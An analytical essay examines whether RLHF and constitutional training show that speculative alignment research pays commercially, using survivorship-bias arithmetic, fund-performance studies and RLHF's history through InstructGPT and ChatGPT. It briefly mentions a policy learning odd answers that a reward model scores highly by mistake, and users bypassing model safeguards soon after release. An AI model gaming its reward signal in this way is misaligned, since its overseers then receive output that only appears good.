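# Survivorship bias in success stories of alignment research turning into products

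## What is the success story, and what would count as a payoff?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional training are methods for shaping how an AI language model behaves. Both came out of alignment research, a field whose members worried early on about AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Companies now use these methods to make commercial assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People who want companies to put more money into alignment research often cite this history as evidence that such spending earns a return. The strength of that evidence depends largely on what happened to the field's other ideas, including those that went nowhere and that few outsiders heard of.

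### Alignment research and the two methods

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Most of the field's peculiar problems come from those more capable systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an account of the company's research strategy, uses chess to explain why: a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's, and people may one day be the novices who supervise AI. Some alignment research is speculative, meaning that when it begins, it addresses a problem that current products do not yet have and has no known commercial use. Much of the field's work is closer to current products. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the company's alignment team, lists among the team's concerns both the risks of future models and the persona of Claude,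 which the company sells now.

RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict text from a vast amount of writing, which isn't enough to make it a good assistant. People compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict what people will like, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The method is attractive because people don't have to spell out what they want, only tell the system whether they got it, as TIME explained in an interview with Paul Christiano, one of the method's principal architects. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT, which the company presented in January 2022 as progress on alignment, according to Fortune (2022).

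Constitutional training replaces many expensive human comparisons with an AI model's judgements. Developers write a set of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its answers and to judge which answers fit the principles better. Anthropic named the original version Constitutional AI, and in 2023 was already crediting it with making the company less dependent on human feedback. Anthropic also wrote that this work "would not have been possible without prior work on RLHF", which is one reason to hesitate before counting the two methods as separate successes.

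### The argument

Put as an argument, the success story runs:

1. Researchers began RLHF to prepare for risks from future AI systems, not to improve a product.
2. RLHF and its successor, constitutional training, became standard in commercial assistants.
3. So companies can expect speculative alignment research to pay.

The third line follows from the first two only if companies earn money from the methods, rather than merely using them, and if RLHF and constitutional training are typical of the research a company would be paying for. Advocates rarely state either premise, and most of the disagreement is about these two.

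AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts its profits into alignment research, has made the case most openly. Alignment researchers long assumed that there would be an "alignment tax", the extra expense or lost performance that comes with building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (AE Studio, 2024) suggested that the tax could be negative, with the methods that align a system also making it more capable. Its main example is RLHF. AE Studio argues that the leading companies have all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they could not compete without it rather than out of heartfelt concern about catastrophe. It also cites a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved large models, while models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) performed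 worse after it.

That post is cautious, conceding that RLHF "probably won't scale" and describing the idea of a negative tax as "fairly speculative and optimistic". *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), an essay published five months later by AE Studio's founder, Judd Rosenblatt, was firmer in tone and added ten recent papers as examples. In one, human judges preferred a small, specialised critic model's feedback on other models' answers to feedback from much larger models. In another, models trained on only about 50,000 examples to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics than models trained to imitate right ones.

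The ten papers are weaker support than their number suggests. In every case, Rosenblatt describes laboratory results, either better scores or answers that judges liked more. The essay doesn't report that any company built one of the methods into a released model or made money from it. Rosenblatt also picked the papers because they show alignment work improving performance, so the list can't show how many papers found the opposite. One of the ten even deals with alignment work reducing performance. This 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues averages a model's internal settings from before and after RLHF to limit the abilities the model loses in RLHF, and that loss is an alignment tax in the ordinary, positive sense.

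Anthropic's version of the story is more guarded. It classes RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate (in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge) as "alignment capabilities" research, and says that such techniques are often "economically valuable, but they do not have to be". Some may be too inefficient to sell, or may become useful only once AI systems are more capable. Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research even though it also made money, and hopes that such cases will encourage other developers to invest in safety. But it spreads its effort over many lines of research because it is uncertain how hard safety will turn out to be, and commercial return plays little part in that choice. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, likewise separates safety from commercial advantage in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), writing that building AI safely "isn't a niche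 concern or a competitive differentiator".

### It can happen, or it happens often

People use the same success story to make two different claims. The modest claim is that speculative alignment research can produce a payoff, and the strong one is that it does so often enough for a company to plan on it.

Rosenblatt moves between a modest claim and a broader one. The essay's modest claim is that alignment-inspired techniques "can translate directly into more competent models", and it grants that nobody expects this of every technique. A few paragraphs later, its message to policymakers is that "on balance, alignment is not a cost", which is a claim about the whole field. Rosenblatt went further in a podcast interview with City Journal (2025), saying that the more a company invests in alignment, "the more you're likely to have your company win in the market". A finance director could act on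 that last claim but would have very little to go on with the modest one.

Rosenblatt does not think that most alignment ideas work. According to the essay, "the vast majority of outlier hunches do not pan out", and in the interview he called research a risky process whose rare successes bring in orders of magnitude more economic value than less ambitious work. AE Studio now describes its own programme as making many attempts, each with perhaps only a small chance of being the one that matters. This suggests a better form of the strong claim, in which most agendas fail but the few that succeed earn enough to cover the rest, as in venture capital. (An agenda is a named line of research that people pursue over several papers or years, such as debate.) That claim is coherent, but testing it requires knowing how often an agenda succeeds and how much a success brings in for the company that paid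 for it, and we can't learn either from the fame of RLHF.

### Use, profit and safety

"Pay" is also ambiguous, because an agenda might pay off in use, profit or safety. It pays off in *use* when developers build or check a released model with the method, in *profit* when the method earns more than it costs, and in *safety* when the method reduces the risk its inventors meant it to reduce. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and RLHF is an example.

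There is little dispute that RLHF is widely used. AE Studio reports that every leading company had adopted it in some form by 2024. In a March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) still taught it as part of the modern recipe for turning a text predictor into an assistant.

Profit is much harder to establish because companies do not report earnings by training method. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration document Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. That figure covers the whole business, and RLHF's contribution cannot be determined from it.

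People who know the subject well have disagreed about how much alignment research contributed to even a single product's success. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that other engineers would have got round to RLHF anyway. A baffled commenter guessed that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF, which they saw as the only substantial difference from the previous model. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational product anyone could try, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

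Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he understood that the reader was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in a year. But the figure was an estimate of ChatGPT's effect, and they never settled how much of that effect was due to RLHF. Investment in an industry is also not the same as profit for the company that funded the research.

Universal adoption is ambiguous evidence of profit. If every serious competitor uses RLHF, a company that refused would fall behind, and in that sense the method is worth having. But it gives none of them an edge over the others, and a company that had waited for someone else to publish the method could have had most of the benefit without paying for the research. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that if a company knows a cheaper way to make its models more capable, money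 spent on alignment is still a cost, even when the alignment work improves the models somewhat. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. That is possible, but showing it would take a comparison of costs, which neither side had.

Whether RLHF has paid off for safety depends on the risk in question. It makes current models' answers less toxic and less dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* reports wide agreement among those who work on the method that this will probably fail once models become more capable than their supervisors. AE Studio, which uses RLHF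 as a success story, also says that the method shapes how current models behave without aligning what lies underneath, and that users bypass new models' safeguards within hours of release.

None of this would have surprised Christiano, who says he worked on RLHF partly so that others could get on with fixing its weaknesses. Its safety benefit is still undecided when judged by the risk he had in mind, and some critics think it could be negative. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises their argument that companies have to align a model before they can release it, so work that aligns only today's models speeds the companies up without making anyone safer. Halberstadt reports that the other side expects the lessons to carry over at least to models a generation or two ahead, which could then help with alignment research.

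The claim that RLHF paid off is plainly true if it means that developers use RLHF, and disputed if it means that RLHF is profitable. Nobody yet knows whether it is true if it means that RLHF makes AI safer. The success story infers profit from use, and some advocates want to infer safety as well.

### The base rate, and who should worry about it

The base rate of payoff is the share of all agendas started that reached a given kind of payoff within a given time. If a company started twenty agendas in one year and its developers were using two of them five years later, the five-year base rate of use would be 10 percent.

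Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that succeeded or remained visible. If two of twenty research agendas are in use, someone who has heard only of those two will greatly overestimate how often agendas get used.

Survivorship bias barely affects the modest version of the success story, which claims only that speculative alignment research can lead to products. One real case proves that, however many failures go unseen, so a critic has to dispute the case itself, for instance by arguing that RLHF was never speculative research. The bias is a serious problem for the strong version, which is a claim about how often such research leads to products. It is also a problem for the venture capitalist's version, because a few large successes can make up for many failures but not an unlimited number, and the success story omits the failures. The strong version may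 still be true, but RLHF's fame doesn't show that it is, since RLHF would be just as famous whether it had been one of three research agendas or one of three hundred.

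## How does looking only at successes distort the estimate?

If successes are easier to hear about than failures, people will overestimate how often alignment research turns into products. A short formula gives the size of the overestimate.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the base rate, or true success rate. Let s be the chance that people remember an agenda that succeeded, and f the chance that they remember one that failed. Remembered successes then make up a share ps of all agendas, and remembered failures a share (1 − p)f. Someone who counts only the agendas they remember will see a success rate of

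ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 5 percent of agendas succeed, and that people remember 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. Out of 100 agendas, people remember on average 4.5 of the 5 successes and 9.5 of the 95 failures. Successes make up 4.5 of the 14 remembered agendas, so the success rate appears to be about 32 percent, more than six times the true rate.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured s or f for alignment research. Both would vary with the audience, because a researcher in the field will know of many abandoned ideas that a finance director has never heard of.

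The apparent odds of success are the true odds multiplied by s/f, where s is the share of successes people remember and f is the share of failures they remember. If the true success rate is 5 percent, the true odds are 1 to 19. When people remember 45 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, the apparent odds are 9 to 19, a success rate of about 32 percent. The result is the same if they remember 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, because only the ratio of s to f matters. When people remember successes and failures equally often, the apparent rate is right on average, however much they forget. When they remember no failures, the apparent rate is 100 percent whether the true rate is 50 percent or 1 percent.

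| True success rate | Apparent rate if successes are twice as memorable | Apparent rate if successes are nine times as memorable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 33% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% |

In proportion, the error is worst where success is rare, which is where one would expect to find speculative research.

Relabelling inflates the estimate further by adding false successes. It means calling work alignment research after it has proved useful, when people began it for other or mixed reasons. If, for illustration, people relabel three useful projects, these join the 4.5 remembered successes, and the apparent rate rises to 7.5 out of 17, or about 44 percent. Relabelling adds no failures, because nobody bothers to relabel a project that came to nothing. The three projects would hardly change the rate if they were added to the full 100 agendas instead of the 14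 that people remember.

We can calculate s and f for one set of medical studies. Drug companies register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval, so the FDA has records of trials that never reach a journal. Turner and colleagues used these records to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* reports that 51 of the 74 trials had published results, so journals carried 14 of the 36 trials that were not positive. That puts s at 97 percent and f at 39 percent. A doctor who relied on the journals would have estimated that 73 percent of trials were positive, when the true figure was 51 percent. The 73 percent doesn't account for the selective reporting of analyses in some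 of the published articles.

The ratio of s to f in that case is about 2.5, well below the 9 in the worked example. At that ratio, a true success rate of 5 percent would look like 12 percent. For the distortion in alignment research to make 5 percent look like 32, its failures would have to be much harder to see than unpublished drug trials were. They may be, since no regulator keeps a register of research agendas, but that is a guess.

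### Why risky work looks good among survivors

Missing failures also distort comparisons between kinds of work. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed how this happens to managers who learn by watching other organisations. They can watch only the organisations that survived, and among survivors a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference in the full population.

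Suppose 100 companies each stake everything on one bold project, and another 100 spread their money cautiously. Half of the bold companies make 20 percent a year and the other half lose 10 percent, while every cautious company makes 5 percent, so both groups average 5 percent. Then the companies that are losing money go out of business. Anyone who surveys the survivors will find the bold ones earning 20 percent and the cautious ones earning 5, and will probably conclude that bold projects earn higher returns on average.

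Speculative alignment research resembles the bold project. It starts with no known commercial use, so its results ought to vary much more than those of routine product engineering. Even if both earned the same average return per dollar, the surviving examples of speculative research would look far better. The venture capitalist could still be right that a few big successes pay for everything else, and the average return on speculative research might be higher. But the survivors would look impressive either way, so we can't tell by looking only at them.

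According to Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised these founders for persisting after early setbacks and winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". Likewise, the people who developed RLHF worked on a problem that products did not yet have, but by definition so did everyone whose speculative agenda led nowhere.

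Krakovsky also notes that companies with a failed strategy either close or change course, which leaves little information about the strategy. Even with good information about both successes and failures, people tend to describe the same decision as visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Denrell concedes that understanding these problems won't tell anyone what does cause success, because luck plays a part and there are so many possible causes.

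Warning readers about the bias may not help them much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people founders of five start-ups that had each been valued at over a billion dollars. One group saw founders who had graduated from college, and another saw founders of the same companies who had dropped out. Participants then bet, with a dollar at stake, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded such a company. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had correctly acknowledged that the examples were hand-picked. Of those who had seen graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of those who had seen no examples.

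The participants were online workers making a small bet on a subject most of them probably knew little about, and a company's board would presumably think harder. A forced choice between two options can also make a slight change of mind look large. Still, most participants said they were at least fairly confident, and many gave their own reasons for a pattern the researchers had created by choosing the examples. AE Studio's caveats about RLHF may temper its readers' conclusions less than one would hope.

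Lifchits and colleagues point out that whoever tells a success story also chooses which feature of the success to credit. RLHF came from people who worried about advanced AI, but it also came from well-funded laboratories with a lot of computing power and some of the world's leading experts in reinforcement learning. Someone could tell the same history, about as convincingly, as proof that reinforcement-learning research leads to successful products.

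### What the bias did to mutual-fund returns

Finance researchers have studied survivorship bias in mutual funds for decades. Investment firms tend to close funds that do badly or merge them into others, and many databases cover only the funds still operating. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) uses numerical examples to show that leaving out failed funds can make past performance seem to predict future performance when it does not.

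Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured the effect on returns by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors had received. Linnainmaa (2010) reports in *Reverse Survivorship Bias* that their estimates of the bias lay between 0.71 and 0.91 percentage points a year on one standard measure. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, listed other early estimates of similar size, including one of 1.4 points for funds that had lasted ten years.

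The finished version of that paper, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 American funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out exaggerated average annual performance by only 0.07 points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years. According to the researchers, this is because firms usually judge a fund on several years of results. If firms closed funds based on a single year, the annual bias would be the same for any sample length. When they wait for several bad years, the bias typically grows with the length of the sample, but at a slowing rate.

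According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, firms merged or liquidated 23 percent of the worst-performing quarter of American stock funds within the next five years, and 10 percent of the best-performing quarter. The best funds were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to survive five years as the worst (90 percent compared with 77 percent). If companies also give research agendas several years before dropping them, survivorship bias will distort a success story that looks back over a decade more than a review of the past year or two.

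*Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study by the asset-management firm Dimensional, comes closest to the formula because it counts successes. It covers 1,557 surviving funds and 2,545 that closed or merged between 1991 and 2020. A fund counted as a success if it had reliably earned more than its exposure to known sources of return would predict. Among the survivors, 4.5 percent were successes, compared with 2.4 percent of all funds. Dimensional calculated that luck alone would have produced 3.2 percent in the full sample. An investor who looked only at the survivors could easily have concluded that some managers had a skill that luck couldn't explain, but the full record doesn't support that conclusion. Successful funds were about twice as likely as the others to survive, and even this modest ratio of s to f was enough to reverse the conclusion.

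Leaving out failures does not always distort the estimate in the same direction. The numerical examples from 1992 showed how leaving out dead funds could create evidence that good performance persists, but Carhart and colleagues found that it weakened such evidence. The result depends on how funds disappear, which researchers could learn only because they had recovered most of the missing records.

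Fund records make survivorship bias fairly simple to correct. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) divides the number of successful funds by the number that existed at the start. Of the actively managed funds that invested in large, fast-growing American companies twenty years ago, 66 percent have closed and fewer than 1 percent beat the average index fund of the same type. This correction is harder to apply to research agendas, which don't have a fund's legal identity, starting date or monthly returns.

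### Errors in the other direction

People can also underestimate how often alignment research succeeds, possibly because companies keep their most useful methods to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post based on published accounts and conversations with current and former employees, reports that the leading AI companies leave at least some of their safety research unpublished. Safer models are often more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to keep good techniques from competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In an extreme case, outsiders might hear of 20 percent of successes and 40 percent of failures, which would make a true success rate of 5 percent look like 2.6 percent.

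But secrecy can also hide failures. The post suggests that a company might hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, so that nobody asks why its products lack it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI also said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. According to the post, most work probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and engineers may not think a small improvement deserves one. If the improvement went into a product, outsiders will never count it as a success.

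Current and former employees disagree about how much of its safety research OpenAI leaves unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on existential risk is published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects of that kind. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen saw more attention going to practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. If the unpublished work is mostly about problems that products already have, it isn't speculative, so leaving it out does little to distort a count of speculative research agendas.

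Researchers have measured the net effect of secrecy among hedge funds, whose managers choose whether to report their returns to databases. Some of the worst funds don't report, and neither do some successful ones, which may already have all the investors they want. A CFA Institute digest (2013) describes a study that used the holdings of funds that invest in hedge funds to recover the missing returns. The missing failures outweighed the missing successes, so the databases overstated managers' skill. AI companies have different reasons for keeping quiet, so the balance could be different for them.

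Some failures are also unusually visible. The press widely covered OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, but a training method that keeps working rarely makes the news. A team's research agendas can also continue elsewhere after it closes, so counting closures may overstate the number of failures.

Finally, an agenda that looks like a failure may only be slow. RLHF would have counted as a failure in a survey taken a year or two after work on it began. Linnainmaa measured a related error in mutual funds. Firms close funds after poor results, which come partly from the manager and partly from bad luck. Closed funds have therefore had worse luck than most, so their records understate their managers' ability. The funds' results would probably have improved if they had stayed open. Larocco (2013) explains in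 *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* that adding closed funds back into a database removes the ordinary survivorship bias but introduces an opposite one. Linnainmaa put this opposite bias at roughly 0.8 percentage points a year, about as large as the original.

A company that abandons an agenda after two disappointing papers may have given up on a good idea in the same way. However, Linnainmaa adds that the reverse bias has no effect on what investors earned. Someone who had put equal amounts into every fund would have received the returns in the records, bad luck included. A company that wants to know what its past research budget earned should likewise count its abandoned agendas as having earned nothing, if they did earn nothing. The early closures make the record look too bleak only as a measure of how good the ideas were, or of what more patient funding would have produced.

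### When the missing failures do no harm

The claim that alignment research never pays puts p at exactly zero, so one genuine success refutes it, whatever anyone left out.

The bias also matters less to someone judging one survivor on its own. Stambaugh, in *Inference about Survivors*, argues that the usual correction for survivorship generally penalizes surviving investments too much, unless one assumes that all investments, including those that failed, have the same expected return and that nobody knows it in advance. A developer deciding whether to use RLHF can test it, and the failure of ninety-nine other agendas would be no reason to think it works less well than the tests show.

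Researchers can learn something about a whole field from successes alone if the sample is representative. Lifchits and colleagues show that if a feature is more common in such a sample than in the population as a whole, things with that feature are more likely to succeed. Suppose that speculative alignment research made up 2 percent of a company's research projects but supplied 10 percent of the methods in its released models. Those projects would be five times as likely as the average project to be used. But the calculation needs a fair sample of all the methods in the models, including those that came from ordinary engineering. RLHF and constitutional training can't serve as that sample, because advocates picked them for having come from alignment research.

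## What does the RLHF case show when followed from its beginning?

RLHF took about seven years to go from one researcher's post to a product the public noticed. The people who developed it did worry about future AI systems, so the first line of the success story is largely true. It is harder to show that RLHF is what turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it had not, strictly speaking, used RLHF to train the first models it sold as products of its alignment research.

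### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a language model that already gives passable answers. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

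Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. Ranking is a quick way to compare answers, because a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The second model, which learns from these comparisons, is called the reward model. It gives every answer a score, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

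P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings predict the results of games similarly. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

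In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like, so without the penalty the policy can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

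### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers were training machines with human feedback well before anyone in alignment took it up. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer's reactions. Riad Akrour and colleagues began publishing on learning from people's preferences in 2011. COACH, by James MacGlashan and colleagues, came out in early 2017 and learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. This work was ordinary machine-learning research into easier ways of teaching machines, mostly on small problems.

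Christiano came to the idea for a different reason. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to have problems, and wanted to work on fixes such as amplification, in which AI systems help people judge. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* dates his first post about it to 2015.

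Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in those difficulties, because they thought human judgements would cost too much for the basic method to work at all. *Efficient feedback*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted alignment writing, explains part of the problem. Researchers can label a set of photographs once and use it to train many image classifiers, but people's judgements of one system's decisions may be little use for training another.

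Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered testing the method with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), persuaded him to use real people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the resulting experiments. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better one. These choices were used to train a reward model, which supplied the agent's reward during training.

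On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that had access to the true reward. Results were less consistent on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

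These numbers largely resolved the objection about cost. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labour, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They described the basic approach as Akrour's, which they had made work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks.

The motives in 2017 were mostly about alignment. The paper cites concerns about AI systems whose goals differ from ours, and OpenAI presented the work as representative of its safety team. But the paper's first example is a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, and someone with no interest in superhuman AI could have wanted such a robot too.

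Extending RLHF to language was slower. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the first one was not ready until 2019. Meanwhile, Geoffrey Irving, who saw RLHF as a step towards debate, had built a larger team to work on it. Language models had also improved greatly. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, came from Google researchers working on translation, so RLHF for language depended on an advance from outside alignment research.

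*Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* described OpenAI's 2019 results. About 5,000 human labels were enough to teach a model to continue text in a given style, while summarising took 60,000. The labellers were told to check summaries for accuracy, and they tended to prefer sentences copied from the source, so the model learned to copy. OpenAI still gave safety as its motive. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues improved the summaries enough that Christiano thought the method looked ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

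From then on, the motives are harder to separate. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as part of a programme to find methods that would work for future systems. They also trained it on requests that paying customers had made while experimenting, and judged it by how well it served such requests. RLHF had begun as speculative research, but by this stage it addressed a problem in current products and so no longer fits that definition.

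ChatGPT had a more commercial origin. John Schulman, who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that he had moved his team to language models only after seeing GPT-3. They built WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, and decided that its successor should hold conversations. Schulman thought of Google's existing chatbots as more for fun. His team found that chat was easier to label than instruction-following, because people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. After OpenAI's first experiments with GPT-4 in August 2022, people "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

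### What InstructGPT's results credit to RLHF

The best-known result in the InstructGPT paper is that labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. The larger model was plain GPT-3, which had received no training on human answers or comparisons, and it lost even when the researchers gave it a carefully written prompt with examples. Readers sometimes disagree about which large model lost, perhaps because the paper's main chart scores every model against a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the small model beat this baseline.

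The small InstructGPT model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so its win over a model more than a hundred times its size reflects the combined effect of both. Isolating the effect of RLHF requires comparing models of equal size that differ only in that last stage. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73 percent of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71 percent of the time.

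The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly divide the credit between RLHF and imitation. InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over the supervised model corresponds to a lead of about 1.0, and its 85 percent win rate over plain GPT-3 to a lead of about 1.7, so RLHF would account for a little over half of the improvement on plain GPT-3. Real preferences don't add up so neatly, so the estimate is no more precise than "around half". Judging by InstructGPT's win rates, for example, the supervised model looks no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, yet the researchers' other comparisons put it ahead. Half the improvement is still a substantial effect, and labellers who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences.

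However, customers got a different model from the one in the paper. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models were now the default for developers who used its service, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. According to a footnote, the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. An earlier version, available since January 2021, had learned only from human-written demonstrations.

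*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the alignment forum LessWrong, corrected an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. Its author had discussed the claim with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't trained the model with RLHF. OpenAI then explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case RLHF contributed indirectly. But for most of 2022, people attributed the product's behaviour to RLHF when OpenAI had trained it another way.

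The first of these models that OpenAI trained with RLHF in the strict sense was text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT. Whether the earlier models count affects how RLHF should be counted in a base rate. Under a reasonable rule that gives an agenda five years to reach use, the field's most famous success is a borderline case. RLHF fails if the five years start with Christiano's post in 2015. If they start with the June 2017 paper, RLHF succeeds only if the January 2022 models count, and otherwise misses the deadline by about five months.

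### Would supervised training have done as well?

In early 2023, Christiano argued with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was the commenter who credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of extra AI investment. They disagreed about how much difference RLHF had made compared with what would have happened without it. Christiano claimed that supervised training on good dialogues would have served ChatGPT nearly as well. Habryka replied that such dialogues would have been much more laborious to produce and that developers would have had less control over the result. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things, and he thought RLHF had removed this obstacle to selling them. Christiano thought the main trouble with earlier chatbots was that the underlying models were far weaker.

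The closest thing to a fair test compares text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, with text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reported mixed results. The RLHF model was slightly worse at classifying 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops when the prompt included four worked examples (87 percent correct against 92). Without examples, its accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's. It was much better at rhyme, but when asked for a one-sentence summary it used 42 words on average, compared with the older model's 23.

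Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had a stake in the result, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Still, the pattern seems informative. RLHF added nothing on this task when the prompt included worked examples, which software developers can provide. Its advantage was largest when the prompt was just a question, which is mostly what members of the public type into a mass-market chatbot. This is a point in Habryka's favour that an average over many tests would hide.

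Schulman's account mostly supports Christiano. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning tools. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, since a model struggles to imitate text it wouldn't have produced itself. He thought several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs, could have got "pretty close", but that doing this "would have been non-trivial".

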